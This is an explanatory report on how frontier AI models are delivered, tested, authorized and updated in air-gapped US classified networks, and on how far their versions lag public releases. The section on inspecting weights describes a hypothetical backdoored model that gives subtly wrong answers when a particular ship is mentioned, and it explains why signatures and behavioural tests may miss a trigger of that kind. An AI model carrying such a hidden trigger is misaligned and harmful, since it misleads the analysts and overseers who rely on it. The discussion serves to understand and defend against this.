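# Model version lag and update control in air-gapped frontier model deployments

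## What an air-gapped model deployment consists of

An air-gapped network has no ordinary connection to the internet or to less secret networks. US defence and intelligence agencies use such networks to run frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The developer supplies a copy of the model, and the government and its contractors run it inside an enclave, an isolated government computing environment. A newer version has to come in from outside, so the enclave's version usually trails the developer's newest public one, and this gap is called version lag. Update control is the practical and legal power to decide when the deployed model, or the software around it, changes.

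Suppose an intelligence analyst on the Pentagon's Secret network gives Claude, Anthropic's model, forty field reports and asks where they contradict each other. Nobody at Anthropic can read the question or the reports. If the answer is wrong, the company will find out only if someone in government passes the complaint on, and its engineers cannot log in to look for the cause. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is deployed. Anthropic supplied the evidence in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, and the government did not rebut it.

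Such deployments have a short history. In November 2024 Anthropic, the data-analysis contractor Palantir and Amazon Web Services offered Claude to agencies through a Palantir system for Secret data, according to Axios's *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). The Pentagon, which government documents have called the Department of War since September 2025, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. In July 2025 it signed prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) traced the tools now on classified networks to those prototypes. On 27 February 2026, after a dispute over permitted uses, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks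 the same day, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, though Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that the announcements gave no date for the models' arrival. In August the district court found Trump's order unlawful. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic. By then, users of Palantir's military software, Maven, were working with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

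### Secrecy levels and Impact Levels

The US government grades information by the harm that disclosure would do. Most of it is unclassified, but agencies must still protect some unclassified information, which is called controlled unclassified information. The classified grades that matter most for AI models are Secret and Top Secret. Separate networks carry the different grades. The Pentagon's unclassified network is NIPRNet, and its Secret network is SIPRNet. Staff call the more secret side of any boundary the high side and the other the low side, so SIPRNet is the high side relative to NIPRNet and the low side relative to a Top Secret network.

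The Pentagon has a second scale for cloud services, the Impact Level. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's information technology agency, defines four levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6, in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

| Impact Level | Data | Usual route for Pentagon users | Who else may use the same cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data and unclassified data of low sensitivity | The internet | Any customer, including the public |
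| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | NIPRNet | Governments at all levels, their contractors and sometimes other firms |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection; unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet | Federal agencies and contractors working for them |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet or another approved circuit | Federal agencies with Secret networks and contractors running Secret systems |

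Only level 6 on DISA's scale covers classified networks. GenAI.mil, the chatbot platform the Pentagon opened to its staff in December 2025, is unclassified, so what happens there is weak evidence about what happens in an enclave. DISA's scale stops at Secret. In its May 2026 announcement, the Pentagon referred to "Impact Level 7", which Breaking Defense described as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Intelligence agencies approve their own cloud services above Secret, and much less public documentation exists on how those work.

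### Isolated clouds and disconnected sites

"Air-gapped" covers two different arrangements. The more common one for frontier models is an isolated cloud region, a group of data centres that a commercial provider builds and runs only for classified work. At Impact Level 6, DISA requires the whole infrastructure to be dedicated and separate from the provider's other systems, but expects it to be an exact or close copy of the commercial product. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes this as a closed, self-contained environment whose processing, storage and management systems connect only to SIPRNet. Because the management systems are inside the boundary, a technician at the provider's ordinary offices cannot restart servers or install software over the internet.

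These regions are large. Microsoft runs its Secret cloud from three sites more than 500 miles apart and staffs it with US citizens who hold security clearances. AWS opened a Top Secret region in 2014 and a Secret region in 2017, which it calls "an air-gapped cloud". When AWS brought its software marketplace into the Secret region, intelligence customers could choose among 170 products from 30 vendors. A region with no internet connection therefore still has resident staff and an established way to take in outside software.

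A fully disconnected site may have neither. DISA's companion guide for agencies using cloud services, the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), allows level 6 clouds to be "standalone or connected to Secret networks". A standalone system might be a few racks of servers in a locked room, which the agency has to supply and repair by itself. The guide makes an agency responsible for the security of every component of a system on its own premises, down to the physical hardware. Claude's 2024 deployment was in the cloud, and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) limits the company's deployment to the cloud and rules out edge devices, meaning computers out in the field. Public information about frontier models on classified networks therefore comes mostly from isolated cloud regions, and standalone sites may not get new versions as easily.

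### The layers of a deployed system

The term "the model" often covers several layers of software that an answer passes through. On a commercial service such as the public version of Claude or ChatGPT, the developer can change any of these layers the same day it decides to, whether by rewriting the model's instructions, adjusting a filter or replacing the model, and the user doesn't have to do anything. An enclave has much the same layers, but some stay fixed from the day of delivery, while whoever operates the system can change the others.

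The weights are the trained numbers that make up the model, and they are fixed. The district court found that deployed Claude models are static and cannot "degrade or change on [their] own". Nobody can patch them like ordinary software, so to update one, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces it.

Much of a model's behaviour is fixed in its weights, including much of what it will refuse to do. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Anthropic says its Claude Gov models refuse less often when a user gives them classified material, and handle intelligence documents and certain languages better. OpenAI has also planned special versions, and contract papers that The Intercept obtained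 mention "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security use. One version of the papers adds that these should have "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI says it rejected that wording, and the Pentagon says no active contract contains it. The model in an enclave may therefore be a variant with no exact public equivalent, which makes it harder to say how many releases behind it is.

The next component is the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the application places ahead of each user's question. The instructions might be to cite source documents or to answer in a set format. Because the prompt is plain text, whoever runs the application can in principle edit it on site without changing the weights. Public documents do not establish who writes it on classified networks. The contractor that builds the application most likely writes it, perhaps with the agency.

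Safety classifiers are separate models that score or block prompts and answers. Developers can retrain them without retraining the main model, so on a commercial service they can respond quickly to a new kind of misuse. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. According to the district court, Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot affect what the model does, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's remaining protection is its usage policy, a contract term that it has no technical means of enforcing.

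OpenAI described a very different design when it announced its agreement. It said it would run its own "safety stack", the layers of protection around the model, and be able to update the classifiers, with cleared OpenAI staff involved. If the deployment works as described, its safeguards are much less fixed than Claude Gov's. However, OpenAI published that account a day after signing, so it is evidence of what the company believed it had agreed to, not of how the system has run since.

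The serving software loads the weights onto processors, queues requests and returns answers. In the 2024 deployment this was Amazon SageMaker, an AWS service for running models, according to the companies' announcement as reproduced by TechPowerUp. Serving software is conventional software, and its operator can patch or reconfigure it without changing the weights. It can also have faults of its own, which may slow answers or cut them short, and to the analyst these would look like faults in the model.

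The last layer is the tools and data that the application connects to the model: document stores, search, maps and the user's email. These are mostly local, and they can affect usefulness as much as the model's version does. An agency could install the newest model and gain little from it if the model could not reach the agency's files. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. The official blamed missing connections. GenAI.mil offered no way for other programs to call the model, no access to the official's inbox and no means of building agents, which are programs that let a model carry out a task in several steps. This is one person's estimate about an unclassified platform, and it compares different models. Access also seems to vary, since Pentagon staff were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build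 agents in July 2026.

### The five parties

On a commercial service, the developer runs these layers or hires the company that does. In a classified deployment, five parties share the work.

The developer trains the model and hands it over. For Claude, the district court found that Anthropic's role in deployment was "limited to providing the model" to the Pentagon or to a main defence contractor. Anthropic does not carry out or supervise the government's evaluation of the model, though it responds to feedback and requests.

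The cloud provider owns and operates the computers, employs the cleared staff who can physically reach them, and takes part in security testing before a model goes into use. DISA requires that the government agency be able to encrypt its stored data with keys that only the agency controls, so that the provider can hold the data without being able to read it.

The integrator is the contractor whose application contains the model. Palantir has been the best-known example. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude's place on classified networks depended on the 2024 deal, under which Palantir and AWS operated the secure software platforms and cloud services that hosted it. Those two companies held the level 6 accreditation, and Claude was a component of their system. Where an integrator holds the main contract, DISA makes it responsible for the compliance of the whole chain, including any cloud or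 data centre it rents. The integrator may also accept the developer's terms of use, as Palantir and other partners did with Anthropic's usage policy.

The authorizing official is a government official who formally accepts the risk of running a system on a government network. For a commercial cloud, an authorizing official at DISA normally approves the service for a given Impact Level, and one at the agency then issues an authorization to operate for the agency's particular use of it.

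The user agency, which DISA calls the mission owner, chooses the service and the Impact Level and remains responsible for its own data. Its other duties depend on what it buys. If it rents bare computing capacity, it must secure the operating systems and applications itself. If it buys a finished application, the provider secures nearly everything, and the agency is responsible only for its data, user accounts and a few settings. DISA requires a written agreement that states how these duties are divided.

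One company can fill several of these roles, as Google does by developing the Gemini models and running a cloud. The division of work so differs between deployments, and most of the contracts that would show it are not public. Biddle and The Intercept had obtained more than 400 pages by September 2026, but only one contract in them, OpenAI's, covered a deployment on classified networks.

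## How a new version reaches a classified network

When a developer releases a new model to the public, the version inside the enclave does not change. Someone has to prepare a copy of the new model, take it across the security boundary, install it, test it and get an official to approve it. No public record covers a single version through all of these steps. The sequence below combines court findings about Claude, cloud providers' instructions for other software, and one delivery of an OpenAI model to a nuclear weapons laboratory.

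| Step | Who does it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public release | Developer | Well documented |
| 2. Choice of that version, or training of a government variant | Developer, with feedback from agencies | Documented for Claude |
| 3. Packaging of weights and serving software | Developer and cloud provider | Inferred from other software |
| 4. Integrity checks | Sender and recipient | Documented for cloud software, inferred for weights |
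| 5. Transfer to the high side | Cloud provider, agency or courier | Methods documented; one delivery of weights described |
| 6. Installation on available chips | Cloud provider or agency | Documented at one laboratory |
| 7. Security tests | Cloud provider, probably with the Pentagon | Documented for Claude |
| 8. Evaluation of the model's behaviour | Pentagon, probably with contractors | Documented for Claude |
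| 9. Authorization | Authorizing official | Documented for cloud services, unclear for single versions |
| 10. Cutover of applications | Integrator and user agency | Partly documented for the 2026 move away from Claude |

Some of these steps can overlap. An evaluator could start testing the public version on an unclassified network while engineers prepare the classified copy. Whether the Pentagon works this way is not public.

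### Preparing the package

An agency may get the public model or a variant. Microsoft offers OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classified customers under its public name, which suggests that they get much the same model as everyone else. Anthropic built Claude Gov from its government customers' feedback and gave it the same safety testing as its other models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). A variant therefore needs extra training and testing before it leaves the developer. Anthropic has not published how long that took, and the date of its June 2025 announcement can't be used to estimate it, because the Pentagon had started using Claude Gov about three months earlier.

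Model weights need serving software that can run them, and a model with a new internal design may need a newer version of that software and new drivers for the chips. An installer on an ordinary server can download missing components from the internet, but one inside an enclave can't, so the package has to include every component. If one is left out, it requires another transfer across the boundary.

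The recipient then needs to know that the package is complete and that nobody has altered it. The usual tool is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. The supplier can also add a digital signature by signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the supplier signed exactly this file.

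Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* describes how to update an air-gapped appliance, a small self-contained version of Google's cloud. An administrator downloads the package to a laptop, checks the signature, copies the files to a USB drive and carries the drive to a machine inside the isolated environment. There the administrator checks the signature again, to detect damage or tampering in transit, and confirms the version number. The upgrade program then checks the machine and its storage, loads the package into a local library, and updates the servers, operating systems, network switch and storage in sequence.

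Google wrote those instructions for its platform software. Weights very probably go through similar checks, since a signature works on any file, but no developer has published its procedure for a classified delivery. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* says customers can verify a download with either SHA-256 or MD5, an older hash function. MD5 is good at catching accidental damage but much weaker against a deliberate attacker, because researchers can construct pairs of different files with the same MD5 hash.

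### Crossing the boundary

A file can reach a classified network over a wired connection or be carried in by hand. The wired route goes through a cross-domain solution, an approved device or service that inspects data and moves it between networks at different classification levels. The National Security Agency's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes these as "controlled interfaces" that people can operate manually or leave to run automatically. The agency's office of the same name oversees them across the government.

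The simplest kind is a one-way link, or data diode. AWS's *What is a Cross-Domain Solution?* describes a common design that uses a single strand of optical fibre with a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other. Data physically cannot travel back, whatever an attacker does to the software. This makes large transfers awkward, because the receiving machine can't request a new copy of a damaged piece. The sender has to add redundant data or send the file more than once, and staff on the high side have to check the result against its hash.

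A diode controls only the direction in which data travels and does not inspect it. OPSWAT, which sells this equipment, describes a typical upward transfer in which one diode carries data into an inspection zone, filters examine and clean it, and a second diode passes the approved data to the high side. AWS also describes a more elaborate device called a guard, which can connect several networks.

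In an isolated cloud region, the provider normally has to supply the transfer route. AWS does not let customers put their own hardware in its data centres, so it built a transfer service, AWS Diode. When AWS published *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020), it offered Diode only to support the US government. New Claude versions may well have reached the AWS Secret region through Diode, but neither AWS nor Anthropic has confirmed this.

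Carrying the data by hand is still common, and engineers call it sneakernet. Bachicha, who leads cross-domain transfers at Sandia National Laboratories, lists it alongside data diodes as a standard method. According to ExecutiveGov's *DISA boosts DevSecOps support through software integration*, DISA has acknowledged that moving software between classified and unclassified systems often means carrying compact discs from one machine to another. DISA introduced a cloud-based transfer service to reduce the use of discs.

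The best-documented delivery of frontier weights was also made by hand. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI staff with an armed escort brought the weights of the o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. The laboratory installed them on Venado, a supercomputer that its researchers share with two other nuclear weapons laboratories. The guards were presumably protecting OpenAI's property, since the weights contained no government secrets at that point and a thief could have run the model without paying.

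The route needs approval before anyone can use it. The requirements come from the general catalogue of security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), plus an additional set for cross-domain devices, according to 2024 slides from CSIAC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity information centre. Security assessment of a new device can take months, as it did for the Air Force's X-ARBITOR before the NSA's office added it to the list of approved products, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR*. Each device goes through this work only once, and later files can use the existing route.

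### Why weights are hard to inspect

Cross-domain filters work best on files whose proper contents are known. A filter can check that an image file is an image, strip hidden code from a document, or rebuild a spreadsheet from its visible cells. A model's weight file is a long array of numbers, and a filter can confirm that the file has the expected size and layout and contains no ordinary program code. The check for code matters because some older model file formats can carry instructions that run when a computer opens the file. Newer formats store only the numbers and their labels.

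None of that reveals how the model will behave. Suppose someone had trained a model to give subtly wrong answers whenever a prompt mentioned a particular ship. The file would not contain the ship's name or the instruction. The behaviour would come from the combined effect of many numbers, none of which looks unusual on its own, so a virus scanner would have nothing to match. Comparing the new file with the previous version would not help much either, because a newly trained model can differ from the old one almost everywhere.

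A valid signature proves that the file is the one the developer signed, so it protects against someone altering or replacing the file in transit. It doesn't protect against a fault, accidental or deliberate, that was already there when the developer signed. In its lawsuit with Anthropic, the Pentagon raised the possibility of a "poisoned" update. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no basis for suspecting Anthropic of planning one, and observed that many defence technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection. To catch such faults, the government has to rely mainly on tests of what the model does.

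### How long the transfer takes

Developers do not usually publish the size of their frontier models, but a round number is enough for an estimate. Take a model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights, and store each one in 8 bits:

10¹² parameters × 8 bits = 8 × 10¹² bits = 1 terabyte

Over a link that carries one gigabit, or 10⁹ bits, per second:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

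This assumes that the link runs at full speed and carries no other traffic. Storing each parameter in 16 bits doubles the time to 4.4 hours. Sending the file four times, to allow for an inspection zone and for errors, takes about nine hours at the original size. Computing the hash adds roughly half an hour on a machine that reads 500 megabytes a second. Sending the file once over a link one hundredth as fast would take just over nine days, so it would be easier to carry the whole model on a single portable drive. The model would fill more than 1,400 compact discs, which makes them a poor choice.

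Moving the data takes hours, or a few days if staff have to arrange a courier and book time on the transfer system, so a delay of weeks or months must have another cause.

A first delivery includes work that later ones don't. By May 2024 Microsoft had spent 18 months putting OpenAI's GPT-4 into an isolated Top Secret cloud, according to CDO Magazine's *Microsoft Helps Pentagon Leverage GPT-4 in Secret Cloud, Without Internet* (2024). The project therefore began around November 2022, about four months before GPT-4 was public. Much of the effort must have gone into building a place for such a model to run, which the next model could also use. In January 2026, Microsoft's *Announcing GPT 5.2 Availability in Azure* offered classified customers GPT-5.2, which was still the newest OpenAI reasoning model on Microsoft's cloud. Its availability doesn't mean that agencies were using it, but it does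 show that a provider with an established route can bring a version in quickly.

### Installation and the supply of chips

The model then needs processors with enough memory to hold it. One copy with a terabyte of weights would need 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, the capacity of NVIDIA's widely used H100, not counting the memory needed for users' questions and documents. Each copy can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a busy service needs many copies.

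A commercial provider that runs short of chips in one region can send requests to another, or take chips from a less urgent customer. An isolated region can use only the hardware on its own side of the boundary. The shortage is worst during an upgrade, because a careful operator will want to run the old and new versions side by side for a while, and that takes chips for both. If there are none to spare, the operator has to take capacity away from current users or wait for more hardware. New chips need money, power, cooling and cleared staff to install them, so the wait could easily be longer than the rest of the delivery.

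Computing capacity can be tight, as it was at Los Alamos, where the laboratory's director for high-performance computing told Vox that demand for the model was immediately overwhelming. Venado had been serving many kinds of unclassified science, and moving it to a secure network cut off some of those projects. That was a major reason the laboratory ordered two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive work, which it planned to start up in summer 2026. The laboratory had agreed to work with OpenAI in January 2025, received the weights in May, and had the model running on the classified network by late August (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Carrying the weights in briefcases can account for very little of those seven months.

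A model may also require a particular type of chip. Shirodkar (2025) announced that Google's Gemini models would run on customers' own premises, including air-gapped ones. Google had adapted the models to NVIDIA's Blackwell systems, which customers could buy through Google or another supplier, so an agency with older processors might have to replace them before installing Gemini.

In the Pentagon's January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised substantial spending on computing capacity and common technical standards for new secure data centres. This is reasonable evidence that the department considers capacity a constraint. But the government has not published the number of AI chips on its classified networks, and nobody has publicly attributed the late arrival of a particular version to a lack of them. The shortage is a likely cause of delay, but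 outsiders cannot estimate how much delay it causes.

### Testing before approval

The court order of August 2026 contains the clearest public account of testing. The district court recorded as undisputed that cloud providers and the Pentagon ran security tests and independent evaluations on each new Claude model due for deployment before it was approved for operational use. They gave the model prompts that imitated real work and compared its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise this testing.

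The order does not define the baselines, but they are most likely the results of earlier or competing models on the same prompts. For the analyst with forty field reports, such a test might use an old set of reports whose contradictions are already known. The evaluators would count how many contradictions the new model found and how many it invented, then compare its results with those of the current version and of experienced analysts. A model could do better than its predecessor overall and still do worse on one task that an agency depends on, so the tests are worth repeating for every version.

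This account came from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, but the government relied on the same description of the testing in its own legal argument, so it is fairly strong evidence that testing happened. It leaves out how long the tests took, how many prompts they used, what counted as a pass and whether any model ever failed. It covers only Claude, and the Pentagon may test OpenAI's or Google's models differently.

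Ramasamy also told the court that Anthropic could supply an update only if both the government and its cloud provider approved, according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting. Either can therefore delay a version that the other is ready to accept.

These tests can only show how a model behaves on the prompts that the evaluators thought to try. They would probably catch a general decline in quality but would probably miss a hidden behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers. Using more prompts makes problems more likely to be found but takes more time, and an expert has to judge the answers that a program can't mark.

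Security review can take months even when transfer is hardly an obstacle, as happened with ChatGPT's launch on GenAI.mil, an unclassified deployment with no air gap to cross. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI expected the launch in early July. ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, about eight weeks later than planned, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described as months of security testing. The reports don't establish that testing caused the delay, and this was ChatGPT's first release on the platform, so a routine new version might be faster.

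### Authorization, and ways to shorten it

After a model passes the tests, the authorizing official must still approve it for a particular system at a particular classification level. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, through which agencies use OpenAI's models, needed a series of these approvals. Microsoft (2025) lists one in September 2024 under FedRAMP, the federal programme for reviewing cloud services, at its highest level for unclassified data. Approval for the Top Secret cloud followed in early 2025, and DISA approved the service for Impact Level 6 in February 2025. If GPT-4 was in the Top Secret cloud by May 2024, full authorization there took at least another seven months, although the Pentagon may have had limited use of the service in the meantime.

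Companies need clearances too. According to the district court, Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get the Top Secret facility clearance that allows it to support classified projects. Like the approval of a transfer device, this vetting delays a supplier's first model but should not delay later ones.

Reciprocity means that one office accepts another's authorization, or the security evidence behind it, instead of starting again. If an Army command has approved a model running in the AWS Secret region and a Navy command wants to use the same model there, the Navy's official can read the Army's test results and check only what is different, such as the Navy's user accounts and data connections. This saves the second office most of its security review. It doesn't shorten the first office's review or establish whether the model is good at the Navy's work.

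The Pentagon's leadership wants offices to accept each other's authorizations to operate (ATOs) more often. In the January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's adoption of AI, to pursue "rapid ATO reciprocity". He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law, and set a target of deploying new models within 30 days of public release. The Department of War document states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". These instructions don't establish how often one office accepts another's approval in practice. Reciprocity may be hardest between the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which have separate rules, though the AWS Secret cloud is authorized under both.

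Continuous authorization shortens the wait for an official's approval. In the traditional process, an official reviews a finished system and authorizes it for a fixed period, and a large change can require another review. Under continuous authorization, the official approves how the team builds, tests and monitors its software. The team can then release updates within agreed limits without a new signature each time. NIST, whose risk management framework federal agencies follow, has a similar concept called ongoing authorization.

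Continuous authorization works well for ordinary software because automated tests can run on every change and give a clear pass or fail. It suits serving software, and perhaps small changes to a system prompt. New weights are harder to approve this way, because an automated test can measure a model's score on a fixed set of prompts, but a person may still have to decide whether a change in how the model answers is acceptable. Continuous authorization also depends on close monitoring after each change, and in an enclave the government and its contractors have to do all of that monitoring themselves.

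It is unclear whether changing a model's weights legally requires a new authorization. There is a sensible argument that it shouldn't, because for network security purposes weights are data that the serving software reads. Replacing them opens no new connections and creates no new accounts, so most of the controls that the official approved stay the same. But the weights determine nearly everything that users see, and a new model may be able to do things that its predecessor couldn't. If an application lets the model run programs or send messages, a more capable model changes the risk even when every setting is the same.

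The limited evidence suggests that the surrounding service most likely keeps its authorization while each new set of weights goes through a smaller review within it. Microsoft's approvals were for the Azure OpenAI service and did not name a model version, and within a year the company was offering GPT-5.2 in the same classified clouds. Each new Claude model, however, had its own tests and its own approval for operational use. If updates do work this way, every version needs a new evaluation, and at least one office still has to do it properly, even with reciprocity or continuous authorization.

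### Cutover

An approved model may still have no users, because each application has to switch to it and developers will usually want to retest the application first. They may have written the system prompt around the old model's behavior, and other software may expect answers in a fixed format that the new model follows slightly differently. The new model may also be slower or use the agency's search tool too often. An integrator with dozens of applications can move them all at once and risk breaking several, or move them one at a time and run both models in the meantime.

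The 2026 move away from Anthropic gives a rough upper limit on how long applications take to switch models. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until the start of September, to remove the company's products. Vincent reported that on 10 September, with some of the work still to move, Emil Michael told reporters that Maven and other Palantir systems had switched months before. Changing suppliers is harder than installing the same supplier's next version, and the lawsuit complicated this change further. But some applications probably switch well before others during upgrades too. Hegseth's strategy calls for systems whose parts other companies can replace without the main contractor's help, which would make each switch easier. Until an application switches, its users stay on the old version, even if the new one is already running in the same data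 centre.

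## How far classified versions trail public releases

The lag that users experience depends on when their application switches to the new version. Agencies do not publish that date, so outsiders have to estimate it from announcements, authorizations and officials' remarks.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is days to first use, the time between a version's public release and its first use in classified work. It doesn't show how old the version becomes before a newer one replaces it.

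"Releases behind" is the number of newer versions that the developer has released to the public. Counting them takes judgement. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and Los Alamos had it running on a classified network by late August. By then OpenAI had also released GPT-5 and o3-pro, which is o3 with more computing time for each answer. Los Alamos was one or two releases behind, depending on whether o3-pro counts as a new version. For a government variant such as Claude Gov, the count may be meaningless.

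The capability gap is the difference between what the classified and public versions can do on the same tasks. It matters most to users but is the hardest to measure, because releases can vary greatly in how much they change. Outsiders also cannot run benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, on a model inside an enclave.

### The arithmetic of a replacement cycle

Suppose an agency chooses the newest public version, takes D months to deliver, test and switch to it, and replaces it every T months. On the day users get the model, D months have passed since the choice. On the last day before its replacement, D + T months have passed. The figure rises steadily in between, so the average is halfway:

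average time since choice = D + T/2

peak time since choice = D + T

If a model is 4 months past its public release when installed (D = 4) and is replaced after 6 months (T = 6), the average lag is 4 + 3 = 7 months and the peak is 4 + 6 = 10 months. If the public gets a new release every three months, classified users are on average 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3, releases behind, and about 3.3 behind just before a replacement. These inputs are illustrative because no agency has published its own.

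Shortening the delay between a model's public release and its classified deployment (D) reduces the average lag more than shortening the interval between classified updates (T) by the same amount. Cutting D from four months to one reduces both the average and peak lag by three months, to four and seven months respectively. Cutting T from six months to three also reduces the peak by three months, but it reduces the average by only a month and a half and doubles the number of versions that someone has to test each year.

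### Announcement, authorization and use

Microsoft's first isolated deployment of GPT-4 has at least three possible dates. Gizmodo (2024) reported that the company deployed the model on a Thursday, which would be 2 May 2024, and announced it the following Tuesday. According to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024), this deployment was for testing, and Pentagon officials had to wait for an authorization before they could use the model for real work. The authorization came on 16 January 2025, when Microsoft (2025) announced that its Azure OpenAI service could operate in the Top Secret cloud.

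OpenAI had released GPT-4 to the public on 14 March 2023. The lag was therefore 415 days to deployment, 420 days (about 14 months) to the announcement and 674 days (about 22 months) to authorization. The date an intelligence officer first used the model on a real case is not public and could be later still.

DefenseScoop reported that the January authorization also cleared GPT-4o for Top Secret use. OpenAI had released that model on 13 May 2024, six days after Microsoft's GPT-4 announcement, so its lag was 248 days. One approval can therefore end a much longer lag for an older model than for its successor.

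Deployments are sometimes reported well before the model is in general use. In February 2026, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Grok had been added to the unclassified GenAI.mil platform on 22 December 2025. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that staff could first use Grok there on 31 August 2026, more than eight months later. A small group may have had access in between, but neither report mentions this.

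It is just as hard to tell when the products announced on 1 May 2026 became available on classified networks. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* listed eight companies that would "provide resources to deploy" their products at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense reported that the companies' AI was now approved for those networks, but that some companies were still finalizing contracts. In *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), DefenseScoop could not establish which companies already had full authorization, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions.

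With Claude Gov, use came about three months before Anthropic announced the models.

### The documented cases

The table below shows the number of days from each version's public release to the event in the third column, which differs by row. GPT-5.2 is included because Microsoft's *Announcing GPT 5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* gives the best recent evidence of a named version in classified clouds.

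| Case | Version and public release | Classified event | Days | Source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Deployment for testing, 2 May 2024 | 415 | Gizmodo, DefenseScoop | First operational use |
| Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Authorization, 16 January 2025 | 248 | DefenseScoop, Microsoft | Installation and first use |
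| Claude through Palantir and Amazon | Claude 3 and 3.5 families, March to October 2024; exact model unknown | Announcement, 7 November 2024 | 16 to 248 | The companies' announcement | Exact model and first use |
| Claude Gov | Unknown | Pentagon use from March 2025 | Unknown | Anthropic for the announcement | Underlying public version, if any |
| Los Alamos | OpenAI's o3, 16 April 2025 | Running on the classified network by late August 2025 | About 130 | Vox and the laboratory | Exact date of first use |
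| Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Offer to customers, January 2026 | 21 to 51 | Microsoft | Exact date, and whether any agency used it |
| OpenAI models in Maven | Unknown | In use by September 2026 | Unknown | Vincent | Version and start date |
| xAI's Grok in Maven | Unknown | In use by September 2026 | Unknown | Vincent | Version and start date |
| Google models on Pentagon classified networks | Unknown | Agreement by 1 May 2026 | Unknown | Breaking Defense | Version, and whether anyone was using it |

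The range for Claude is wide because the announcement named two families of models. Anthropic had released the first Claude 3 models on 4 March 2024 and an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, without changing its name. Users in November could have had a model that was two weeks or eight months old.

The intervals get shorter over time, but they don't form a trend, because a test deployment, an authorization and a commercial offer are different events. The Microsoft rows for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are the easiest to compare because both record when the provider had a model in place. The interval fell from 415 days to at most 51, partly because the first project included construction. McKay reported in *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies* that Microsoft had to overhaul an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. Providers seem to have become much faster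 at their own part of the work, but it is unknown whether agencies have become faster at testing and switching.

Every row also shows the lag when a version arrived. No public source says when an agency replaced one classified version with the next, so T has no documented value. Users' average lag could be several months longer than any figure in the table.

### The 30-day order

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed a Department of War strategy memo telling the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange a delivery schedule with AI companies that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He made this target a primary criterion for future model purchases. Under the heading "AI Model Parity", the memo states that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". Hegseth also said the department must be able to sustain rapid updates "across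 all echelons".

Full compliance would greatly reduce the lag. If a developer released a version every three months and the Pentagon switched to each one exactly a month later, users would be one release behind for one month out of every three and up to date the rest of the time. On average, they would be a third of a release behind, compared with 2.3 releases in the earlier example.

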